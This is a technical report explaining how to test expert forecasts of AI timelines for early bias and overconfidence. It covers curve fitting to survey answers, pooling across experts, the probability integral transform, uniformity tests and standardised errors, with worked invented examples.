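# Calibration tests for expert AI timeline forecasts: detecting early bias and overconfidence

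## AI timelines as probability distributions, and two ways they can be wrong

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. Researchers usually ask an expert for several probabilities or dates instead of a single year. This process is called elicitation, and researchers use the answers to build a timeline distribution, which is a probability distribution over the date on which AI will reach a particular milestone. The milestone can be as small as folding laundry or as large as doing every human job, as long as people can later establish when it happened.

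Once a milestone has happened, anyone can check where its actual date fell in an expert's probability distribution. One such check shows very little, because an expert who gives a milestone a 10% chance of coming after 2035 has allowed for it coming that late. Calibration tests are statistical tools that look across many milestones for two faults. The distributions may be too early or too late as a group, or they may be too narrow, so that actual dates keep falling in ranges the experts considered very unlikely. A forecaster can have either fault without the other, and shifting a distribution that is too narrow won't correct it unless it is also widened.

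Experts almost never give a full probability distribution. They give about three numbers, and an analyst fits a curve to them, then often combines the curves of hundreds of people. A test of the experts' timelines is therefore partly a test of how the analyst fitted and combined the curves.

### Question formats

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, is an example of the year-and-probability format. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues took part. Each forecast for a milestone consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and filled in the years, and the other half did the reverse.

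In the fixed-probabilities version of the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, respondents read a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In the 2023 fixed-years version, respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

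The two question formats should produce the same curve, but they don't. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw 2023 answers. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer for 20 years was only 30%, and the median did not reach 50% until the 40-year question. After curve fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 years for fixed years. They weight the two formats equally and say they do not know which is more accurate. The two groups of respondents differed only by chance, so at most one format can produce correctly centred forecasts, and some of the bias a test detects may come from the question rather than the expert.

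Wording has an even larger effect. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast put the 50% point for this at 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, although the two sound similar and differ mainly in asking about occupations rather than tasks.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. For a quantity such as a test score, panelists give quantiles, typically the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The outcome should fall below a panelist's 25th percentile a quarter of the time. For yes-or-no events, such as AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given date, panelists give probabilities. Accuracy prizes are based on scoring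 rules under which panelists get the best expected score by answering honestly.

The choice of quantiles affects what a later test can detect. Half of all outcomes should fall outside an interval from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so a modest number of resolved questions can show whether the middle of the distribution is about the right width. That interval does not directly show how long a delay the expert considers a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred possibility. The 10% and 90% points in ESPAI extend far enough to cover the one-in-ten delay, but not the one-in-a-hundred delay.

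### From three points to a curve

To get a probability for every date, the analyst picks a family of curves and adjusts its parameters until the curve passes near the expert's three points. The ESPAI analysts used the gamma family, which covers positive numbers and has two parameters, one for shape and one for scale. Another common choice for waiting times is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, use it to forecast the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby regions. Its cumulative probability is

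F(t) = Φ((log t − ξ) / τ),

where t is the waiting time, Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and ξ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the log waiting time.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of distribution family matters. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. A lognormal curve passes through all three points, and so does a log-logistic curve, which is similar but has a fatter tail. An exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with shape parameter 1, passes through the last two points and comes close to the first.

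| Curve | Chance within 10 years | 95% date (years) | 99% date (years) | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 1 | 29% | 86 | 133 | 29 | 29 |
| Lognormal | 25% | 108 | 218 | 34 | 46 |
| Log-logistic | 25% | 128 | 363 | 43 | infinite |

If the milestone arrives in year 25, the choice of curve hardly matters, since all three put the cumulative probability there at 58% or 59%. But the expert gave no forecast beyond year 40, and the curves differ greatly far past that point. The chance of a wait longer than 200 years is about one in a thousand on the gamma curve and one in forty on the log-logistic. The standard deviation ranges from 29 years to infinity across curves that look the same, so any test that divides a forecast error by the standard deviation depends on which curve is used.

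Experts' answers often don't fit a gamma curve exactly, because a gamma curve can match any two points but generally not three. Adamczewski found a systematic error in the ESPAI fits. The earlier analyses minimised the squared difference between stated and fitted probabilities. When no gamma curve suited the answers, this method tended to match two points exactly and miss the third by a wide margin, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% point. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% probability by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitted curve therefore put the chance of the event coming after year 150 at one in 5,000, when the respondent had put it at one in ten.

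Squared error penalises a gap of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although the gap reflects a far larger difference of belief near certainty. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalises gaps near 0% and 100% much more heavily, or preferably a flexible curve that passes through all three points. He informally estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. But these were a minority, and when he averaged everyone's curves, neither the loss function nor the curve family made much difference to the result. The gamma curve therefore seems harmless for a headline date. It is less suitable for testing individual experts for overconfidence, because that test relies heavily on the points that the poor fits missed.

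LEAP's analysts face the same problem with less information. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma curve when the quantity has a limit on one side only, and a beta curve when it has limits on both sides, as a percentage does. They warn that the curves are extrapolated below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, and may be less reliable there.

### Events that may never happen

Gamma and lognormal curves both assume that a milestone will eventually arrive, because their cumulative probability approaches 100%. An expert who thinks it might never arrive can't express that by filling in years. In Adamczewski's table, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is 50 years but the mean is 457,000 years, so a few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, seemingly to express this doubt. The fixed-years format lets respondents express it by answering 0% at every horizon, but a curve that must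 approach 100% then has to be fitted to three zeros.

A cleaner method splits the question in two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a 2026 wave in which LEAP panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the 25%, 50% and 75% years on the assumption that this happens. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by the first answer gives the overall probabilities. If an expert's first answer is 80%, the overall probabilities of the event by those three years are 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall median is then later than the conditional median, at the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. If the first answer is below 50%, the overall distribution has no median before 2100.

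A timeline forecast has no finite mean if it gives "never" a probability above zero, because the mean weights each possible date by its probability and "never" is infinitely distant. Substituting a finite date for "never" doesn't help much, because the mean then depends heavily on the date chosen. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that the milestone is ever reached, with a mean date of 2050 if it is. Coding "never" as 2100 gives an overall mean of 2060, and coding it as 3000 gives 2240. Cumulative probabilities remain well defined at every date and level off below 100%.

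The LEAP question does not strictly separate "never" from "after 2100" either. Weather forecasters face the same problem on a smaller scale. Some of the simulated autumns that Cunen and colleagues use end before the temperature drops below freezing. They record such a run as censored, meaning that the date is known only to fall after the end of the simulation.

### Calibration, bias and the logic of a test

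A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For timeline distributions, this means about 10% of milestones should arrive by their 10% dates, half by their median dates and 90% by their 90% dates.

Two forecasts can both be calibrated even when one is more useful than the other. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives the example of a quantity whose average shifts from case to case. One forecaster sees each shift and issues a narrow distribution around the right average. Another knows only the long-run record and issues the same wide distribution every time. Both are calibrated, but the first is more useful. The usual goal is therefore the narrowest distribution that is still calibrated, but a calibration test doesn't measure how narrow a distribution is.

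Early bias means that forecast dates fall systematically before the real ones, and late bias means that they fall after. Overconfidence means that the distributions are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails more often than the forecaster stated. One milestone isn't enough to tell these errors apart. If an expert's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2033 and the event happens in 2036, the interval may be too early or too narrow, or the expert may just have been unlucky. Across many milestones, early bias causes most misses to fall after the interval, while overconfidence causes misses on both sides.

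In this report, "early" and "late" describe the forecast, not the event. A forecast is early when the event happens after the forecast date, so its error, the real date minus the forecast date, is positive.

Many AI forecasts predict a score at a fixed date rather than the date of an event, and their errors have the opposite sign. LEAP asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If the real score is above the forecast, progress was faster than the expert expected, and the forecast counts as late. A best-so-far score on a fixed set of problems cannot fall, so the chance that it is at least 75% on a given date equals the chance that AI reached 75% by that date. A panelist whose median score for the start of 2031 is 75% has therefore implied that date as the median for reaching 75%.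 Combining score forecasts with date forecasts requires reversing the sign of the errors for one kind first, because otherwise a consistent bias toward early or late forecasts can cancel out.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise assumption that the data might contradict. Here, the null hypothesis is that the forecaster is calibrated. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as inconsistent with the null hypothesis as the observed ones, if the null hypothesis is true. Testers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the forecaster is miscalibrated by a stated amount.

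Suppose a forecaster is tested on ten independent milestones. If the forecaster is calibrated, each milestone has an even chance of arriving after its median date, like a fair coin toss. Eight late arrivals would look like early bias, but ten fair tosses give a split of eight to two or more lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the test does not reject calibration. Rejecting it for early bias takes at least nine late arrivals. Now suppose the forecaster's dates are too early by about half a standard deviation, so that each milestone has a 70% chance of arriving after its median. Nine or ten milestones would then arrive late only about 15% of the time. The test's power is therefore about 15%, and it would miss this fairly large bias about 85% of the time. With so few outcomes, a failure to reject is weak evidence that the forecaster is calibrated.

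### From many experts to one curve

Most published timelines come from panels, and the two natural ways to average a panel's forecasts can give very different results. Linear pooling averages the experts' probabilities that the event will have happened by 2030, by 2031, and so on. ESPAI uses this method to produce its combined curve. Quantile averaging instead averages the experts' median years and, separately, their 10% and 90% years.

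Suppose expert A's forecast is a normal distribution centred on 2030 and expert B's is one centred on 2040, both with a standard deviation of 2 years. Their 90% intervals are each about 6.6 years long and don't overlap. A's runs from late 2026 to early 2033, and B's from late 2036 to early 2043. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps and a 90% interval of 15 years, from 2027.4 to 2042.6. Its variance is the average variance of the experts' distributions, 4, plus the variance between their centres, 25, so its standard deviation is 5.4 years. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a single hump centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 2 years. Its 90% interval is as short as either expert's and lies mostly in the gap between their intervals, on dates that both consider unlikely.

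A panel's probability average can be calibrated even when none of its members is. Suppose this disagreement repeats over many milestones, with one coin toss deciding which expert forecasts the earlier date and another deciding whose distribution the real date comes from. The probability average is then perfectly calibrated, and its 90% intervals contain 90% of the real dates. Each expert's own 90% intervals contain only about 45%, with the missed dates falling both before and after the intervals, so each expert is severely overconfident. The quantile average does worst, at about 20%.

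The extra width of the probability average comes entirely from disagreement among forecasters. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. They argue that quantile averaging can still give the better forecast, even when the probability average is itself overconfident.

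Widening can also make forecasts worse. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if the members of a panel are calibrated and their forecasts differ, the average of their probabilities, called a linear pool, is too wide. The pooled curve's cumulative probability at the real date is the average of the members' cumulative probabilities at that date. For a calibrated member, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events. Their averages bunch towards the middle unless the members' values always match, so real dates land near the centre of the pooled curve too often. They suggest that linear pooling works in practice because the human and model forecasts it combines are so often too narrow.

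Evidence from other fields, none of it specific to AI timelines, supports averaging experts' probability distributions. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, used data from training exercises and found that averaging overconfident experts improved calibration quickly up to five or six people and only modestly after that. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts assessed 580 quantities with known answers from their own fields. For about three quarters of those experts, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated. For the same collection of studies, Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reports that the equal-weight probability average fails at the 5% level in 2 panels and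 the quantile average in 28. Two failures is about what chance would produce if all 49 pooled forecasts were perfectly calibrated. With only around a dozen quantities per study, the tests have limited power and may have missed faults in the pooled forecasts, but that makes it no easier to explain why the quantile average failed so much more often.

For AI surveys, the method of combining answers matters more than the choice of curve. Adamczewski compared ESPAI's average of probabilities with a median, which gives the same answer whether one takes the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability. Averaging the years themselves was unworkable because a few very large answers dominate the result. In every case he plotted, the median curve was narrower than the mean curve, starting below it and later overtaking it. His preferred version, which also merges the task and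 occupation questions and uses flexible curves, puts a 20% chance at 2048, 50% at 2073 and 80% at 2103. The original method gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for tasks alone. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and picks it for convenience.

He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one of two forecasts changes from 1% to 0.1% while the other stays at 10%, the ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. That would be an advantage if the extreme answers deserved trust, but in the ESPAI data so many fitted curves are practically 0% or 100% in any given year that the method doesn't work.

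The individual forecasts behind the combined curve vary hugely. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The thin band around the average in earlier ESPAI charts shows only how precisely the survey estimated that average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert views.

LEAP's figures show the same gap between pooled and individual forecasts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median 25th percentile among panelists was 9% and the median 75th percentile was 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all the quantile questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. Testing the pooled distribution is therefore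 different from testing the typical panelist, and one could easily pass while the other fails.

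## The probability integral transform test

A calibration test has to combine forecasts with very different spreads. An expert may give laundry folding a spread of three years and the automation of every job a spread of sixty, so an error of five years would be large for one and trivial for the other. The probability integral transform (PIT) puts both on the same scale. For each milestone, the analyst takes the forecast's cumulative distribution F and reads off its value at the real date T:

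u = F(T).

The PIT value, u, is the probability that the expert gave to the milestone arriving by its actual arrival date. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and the milestone arrives at the start of 2032. That is 0.8 standard deviations after the centre, so the expert had given a 79% chance of arrival by then (u = 0.788). A value near 1 means the forecast was early, and a value near 0 means it was late. For forecasts of a score on a fixed date, whose errors have the opposite sign, the analyst should use 1 − u instead.

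If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. To prove it, assume that the real date T does follow the distribution F, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. For any p between 0 and 1, F(T) is at most p exactly when T is at most F⁻¹(p), the date by which the forecast gives the milestone a probability p of having arrived. Therefore

P(u ≤ p) = P(T ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

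which is the definition of a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The shape of F drops out, so an analyst can pool values from a gamma curve for one milestone and a lognormal curve for another. The proof does need F to be continuous. If an expert puts a 30% chance on the year 2030 and says nothing about the months, a milestone reached in 2030 could have a PIT value anywhere in a range 0.3 wide, depending on how the analyst spreads the probability over the year.

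Here are ten PIT values for an invented expert and ten invented milestones, sorted from lowest to highest:

0.055, 0.184, 0.382, 0.540, 0.655, 0.788, 0.864, 0.933, 0.977, 0.998.

The ten values average 0.64, whereas a calibrated expert's would average about 0.5. Seven of the ten milestones came after their median forecast dates, and three have values above 0.9, where one would be typical. This looks like early bias, but ten values may be too few to show it, even assuming the milestones are independent.

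### From Rosenblatt to economic forecasting

The transform is older than its use in checking forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces it at least to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1933, although most later work cites Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952).

Rosenblatt's method transforms several related quantities in sequence. It passes the first through its own cumulative distribution, and each later one through its cumulative distribution given all the earlier values. He proved that the resulting values are independent as well as uniform. Analysts can therefore apply standard tests to them, and Rosenblatt named the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, von Mises and chi-square tests.

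Suppose an expert's dates for two milestones follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, and both milestones arrive one standard deviation late. Taken separately, each has a PIT value of 0.84. Conditioning on the first milestone's arrival date moves the forecast for the second later by 0.8 standard deviations and narrows it to 0.6 of its former width. The second milestone is then late by only a third of the new standard deviation, and its PIT value falls to 0.63, because most of the apparent early bias in the second forecast came from the same surprise as in the first.

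A survey respondent who dates several milestones in one sitting normally gives only a separate distribution for each. If these are calibrated, each PIT value is still uniform, but the values may rise and fall together, and the standard tests assume they are independent. Rosenblatt also pointed out that the quantities can be taken in any order, and each order gives a different set of values. Ten milestones can be ordered in more than three million ways, so an experimenter could try many and keep the one that gives the preferred result. He didn't consider this a special weakness of the method, since the same temptation exists wherever several tests are available.

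Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, turned the transform into a way of judging forecasters. His "prequential" approach, named from "predictive" and "sequential", considers only the forecasts someone issued and what then happened. It ignores the theory behind the forecasts and how the forecaster would have responded to other events. Dawid shows in his slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, that forecasts matching the process that generates the outcomes produce independent uniform values, whatever that process is. The analyst can therefore test the forecasts without knowing the process. This is useful for AI timelines because nobody knows the true probability that a milestone would arrive in a given year, even afterwards.

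Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) brought the method to economics in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. Users with different things to lose may disagree about which of two flawed distributions is better, but every user does at least as well, on average, with the correct distribution as with any other. It therefore makes sense to test whether a forecast distribution is correct. They proved that correct forecasts give independent uniform PIT values when each forecast in a sequence is made with knowledge of all earlier outcomes. The forecasts don't have to come from a statistical model. One of their examples is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' probability distributions for inflation since 1968 and is fairly similar to the surveys that ask researchers about AI.

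### Reading the histogram

Diebold and colleagues thought a formal test alone would be of little practical use, because an analyst who rejects uniformity still doesn't know what is wrong with the forecasts. They preferred to draw a histogram of the PIT values, which should be flat, and to add a band showing how much each bar would vary by chance.

If forecast dates are too early, PIT values cluster near 1, and if they are too late, the values cluster near 0. Forecast distributions that are too narrow leave too many outcomes in both tails, which makes the histogram of PIT values U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. The table shows the percentage of PIT values that would fall in three ranges if the forecasts and the real dates all followed normal distributions.

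| Forecasts | u below 0.1 | u from 0.4 to 0.6 | u above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Early by half a standard deviation | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| Late by half a standard deviation | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Too narrow (real spread 1.5 times the stated one) | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Too wide (real spread two thirds of the stated one) | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Early by one standard deviation on half the questions, late by one on the rest | 20% | 12% | 20% |

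A histogram can also combine these patterns. Diebold and colleagues tested a crude forecast that used the same normal distribution every day for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. They compared it with 4,298 days of returns from 1979 to 1995. The histogram had a bump in the middle and a wing at each side, a shape they call a butterfly, because very small and very large market moves were both more common than the normal distribution predicted.

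Such patterns are unmistakable with thousands of days but rarely with ten milestones. When ten values are sorted into ten bins, a calibrated forecaster will put three or more of them into any given bin about 7% of the time, so a bar three times its expected height is weak evidence. Wider bins help a little. In five bins, the invented expert's values give counts of 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, compared with an expected two per bin. The counts lean to the right and dip in the middle, which could reflect early bias with slight overconfidence. The pattern could also be random, since a calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of putting at least four of ten values into the last bin. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate to plot the cumulative share of PIT values against a diagonal line, which avoids having to choose bins.

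### A U-shape without narrow forecasts

The last row of the table is nearly identical to the row for forecasts that are too narrow, although every forecast in it has the right width. Gneiting and colleagues use this case as an example of an uncalibrated forecaster. The centre of each distribution is off by one standard deviation, and a coin toss decides the direction. Values pile up near 1 for the half of the questions where the forecast is too early, and near 0 for the half where it is too late. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns meteorologists that a U-shape, which they commonly take as a sign that a set of simulated forecasts varies too little, can also come from this kind of error.

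An AI expert could easily have this fault, for example by expecting robots too soon and mathematical results too late. A histogram of all the milestones together would then be U-shaped. Moving the robot dates later and the mathematics dates earlier would fix the problem with no loss of precision. Widening every distribution, the natural response to a U shape, would also bring the histogram closer to flat, but it would throw away useful information.

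With enough milestones of each kind, separate histograms for robots and mathematics would reveal the mistake. The analyst should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because sorting resolved milestones into "early" and "late" groups afterwards can create an apparent bias in each.

Whether this expert is biased or overconfident is partly a matter of definition. If nobody could have known in advance which subjects' milestones would arrive earlier than forecast and which later, the expert should have used wider distributions, and it seems fair to call the forecasts overconfident. If the pattern of errors is stable enough to predict the next robot milestone, it is better to treat it as two biases.

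### Flat histograms from poor forecasts

A flat histogram doesn't show that the forecasts are informative, since a forecaster who knows only the long-run record can be calibrated too, as in Gneiting and Ranjan's example.

Gneiting and colleagues tested how far this goes with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, whose centre moved randomly from one case to the next. They compared four forecasters:

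- The ideal forecaster knew the centre each time and gave exactly the right distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored the centre and always gave the same wide distribution.
- The unfocused forecaster knew the centre but gave half the weight to a second distribution, one unit higher or lower at random.
- The last forecaster, which they took from Hamill, handed each question to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts were half a unit too high, another's were half a unit too low, and the third's were centred correctly but 30% too wide.

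All four histograms were essentially flat. The PIT values are exactly uniform in theory for the climatological and unfocused forecasters. They are not quite uniform for Hamill's forecaster, but the cumulative share stays within 0.0032 of the diagonal, a difference that would take an enormous number of outcomes to notice. Every one of the students' forecasts is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel in the histogram because the two biased students together produce a shallow U-shape, and the hump from the student with wide distributions fills it in.

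Other measures distinguish the four forecasters. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues also used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. Lower scores are better, and both vagueness and miscalibration raise the score. The ideal forecaster averaged 0.56, Hamill's 0.61, the unfocused forecaster 0.63 and the climatological forecaster 0.78.

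Diebold and colleagues simulated financial data in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. A fixed distribution that didn't account for the alternation still produced an almost perfectly flat histogram, and only a check for patterns over time revealed the problem. For AI timelines, a flat histogram is therefore a reason not to shift or stretch an expert's distributions as a group, but it isn't a reason to prefer them to another expert's.

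### Three tests of uniformity

Statisticians have several ways to turn the distance from a flat histogram into a single number. Let G(p) be the share of PIT values at or below p. For a calibrated forecaster, G(p) should be close to p everywhere, so a plot of G should stay near the diagonal. With n milestones, three common statistics measure the gap as follows:

- Kolmogorov-Smirnov: D = max |G(p) − p|
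- Cramér-von Mises: W² = n ∫ (G(p) − p)² dp
- Anderson-Darling: A² = n ∫ (G(p) − p)² / (p(1 − p)) dp

The maximum and both integrals run over p from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap. The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, so a moderate gap over a wide range of p can count for more than a large gap over a narrow range. The Anderson-Darling statistic also adds up squared gaps, but divides each by p(1 − p), which gives extra weight to both ends because the gap varies less there. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of G(p) is p(1 − p)/n, so a gap of 0.05 is unremarkable at the median but surprising at p = 0.01.

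In the invented example, the largest gap comes just below the sixth value, 0.788. Five of the ten values are smaller, so G is 0.5 where it should be almost 0.788, and D is 0.288. The test rejects calibration at the 5% level only if D exceeds about 0.41, which would happen, for instance, if only one of the ten values were below 0.52.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value (approximate) | p-value (approximate) |
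|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Anderson-Darling | 1.94 | 2.49 | 0.10 |

None of the three tests rejects calibration, although the values lean high. The p-values differ by a factor of three because the expert's most surprising outcomes, 0.977 and 0.998, are close to 1, where the Anderson-Darling test gives more weight. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the data, since picking the smallest of three p-values makes false alarms more likely.

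These tests respond to any departure from uniformity, but this generality reduces their power against any particular fault. An analyst who mainly suspects early bias can instead test the average directly, for example after converting each PIT value to a normal score, the matching point of the standard normal distribution.

### Which faults each test detects

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is much better at detecting bias than overconfidence. If forecasts are early by half a standard deviation, the cumulative curve lies below the diagonal everywhere, and the largest gap in a very large sample would be 0.20. If the real spread is 1.5 times the stated one, the curve lies above the diagonal in the lower half and below it in the upper half, and neither gap exceeds 0.10. The critical value shrinks with the square root of the number of milestones, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times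 as many. Ignoring sampling noise, the gap reaches the 5% critical value at roughly 50 milestones for the early forecasts and 200 for the overconfident ones.

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared the tests by simulation. The simulation drew between 5 and 50 PIT values at a time for four imaginary experts, who were calibrated, overconfident, underconfident or prone to overestimate, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the expert who overestimated, all three tests gave lower p-values than a chi-square test, which only counts how many outcomes fall between the expert's stated quantiles. For the overconfident expert, the Anderson-Darling and chi-square tests were more sensitive than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests. The ordering was similar for the underconfident expert. Anderson-Darling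 therefore seems the best of the three general tests for timelines, where both early bias and overconfidence are plausible.

Some tests don't detect bias. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) builds a test from a version of the continuous ranked probability score that depends only on how far each PIT value is from 0.5. Ten values of 0.9 therefore score the same as five of 0.9 and five of 0.1. The test is sensitive to overconfidence, but it doesn't distinguish an expert who is always early from one whose errors go both ways, and it gives its best score to an expert whose values are all exactly 0.5. Nane and Cooke acknowledge both weaknesses, and Rongen and colleagues advise against using the test because it encourages experts to give distributions that are too wide.

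Rongen and colleagues also applied the tests to 6,864 individual estimates by real experts, taken from the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed. The PIT values cluster at both ends, which Rongen and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. They are probably right, but Hamill's warning applies here too. On average, about twelve experts answered each question, so questions on which most of a panel erred in the same direction would add to both ends of the pooled histogram.

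How many experts pass depends heavily on the curve that the analyst fits to their quantiles. Rongen and colleagues tried a piecewise uniform curve and a metalog. The piecewise uniform curve spreads probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles and ends slightly beyond the most extreme value that any expert on the panel gave, or beyond the real value if that is more extreme. The metalog is a flexible smooth curve whose tails usually follow from the expert's own quantiles. An outcome far above an expert's 90% interval often gets a PIT value only slightly above 0.95 on the piecewise curve, because the panel's range stretches the tail, but close to 1 on the metalog.

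At the 5% level, 46% of the experts pass the Anderson-Darling test with the piecewise curve and 17% with the metalog. Switching to the metalog has a smaller effect on the other tests, lowering the share who pass from 58% to 49% for Kolmogorov-Smirnov and from 62% to 48% for Cramér-von Mises. The chi-square test doesn't use the curve, so 27% pass either way.

It is hard to say which curve is closer to what the experts believed. Rongen and colleagues took the studies that asked for five quantiles, deleted the 25th and 75th percentiles, and tried to recover them from the other three. Both curves did badly, though the piecewise curve did somewhat better on average. They recommend asking for more quantiles if the analyst needs the whole distribution. They keep the chi-square test as the default for weighting experts.

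The same uncertainty affects the invented example. Suppose the expert's tenth milestone came well after the last date the expert was asked about, and a curve with a fatter tail would put its PIT value at 0.98 instead of 0.998. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance wouldn't change. The Anderson-Darling statistic would fall from 1.94 to 1.75, and its p-value would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13. The change is small with one such milestone out of ten, but an expert with several very late outcomes could pass or fail depending on a part of the curve that the expert never gave.

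## Standardised errors: separating early forecasts from narrow ones

A failed test of uniformity doesn't tell the analyst whether to move an expert's dates or widen the distributions. It helps to measure each miss in units of the expert's own stated uncertainty. The standardised error of a forecast is

z = (T − m) / s,

where T is the real date, m is the mean of the forecast and s is its standard deviation. In the earlier example, where the milestone arrived two years after the centre of a forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, z is 0.8. A positive value means the forecast was early. Over many calibrated forecasts z averages 0 and has a variance of 1, whatever the shape of the distributions, as long as their means and standard deviations are finite. Early bias raises the average, and overconfidence raises the variance.

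Dividing each error by its own standard deviation is a stricter test than checking whether the average squared error matches the average stated variance. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) contrasts the two. Suppose the expert with standard deviations of 3 years for laundry folding and 60 for the automation of every job misses the first by 60 years and the second by 3. The two averages match exactly, although the standardised errors are 20 and 0.05.

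The real date can be uncertain too, because people may argue for months about whether an AI system has met a milestone's definition. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, handles uncertain reference values by adding their variance to the forecast's variance, assuming the two are independent. If the forecast and the real date each have a standard deviation of half a year, an error of one year gives z = 1.4 instead of 2. Weather forecasters allow for measurement error in a similar statistic, the reduced centred random variable. A perfectly reliable forecasting system has no bias and a dispersion of 1 on this measure (R Documentation, *Reduced centered random variable*).

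### Skewed dates and log time

Timeline distributions usually have a long tail of late dates and can't start before the day of the forecast, which makes ordinary standardised errors lopsided. Take the lognormal curve fitted earlier to a hypothetical expert's 10-, 20- and 40-year answers, which has a mean of 34 years and a standard deviation of 46. It gives a 9% chance of arrival before year 5 and a 9% chance of arrival after year 80, so arrival in either year would be equally surprising, but z is −0.6 for year 5 and 1.0 for year 80. Arrival exactly on the median date gives −0.3, as if the forecast had been slightly late, and no arrival can give a value below −0.73.

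Working with the logarithm of the waiting time removes the problem for this curve. If ξ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the log waiting time, the standardised error becomes

z = (log t − ξ) / τ,

where t is the wait from the day of the forecast. For arrival in years 5, 20 and 80, z is now −1.35, 0 and 1.35.

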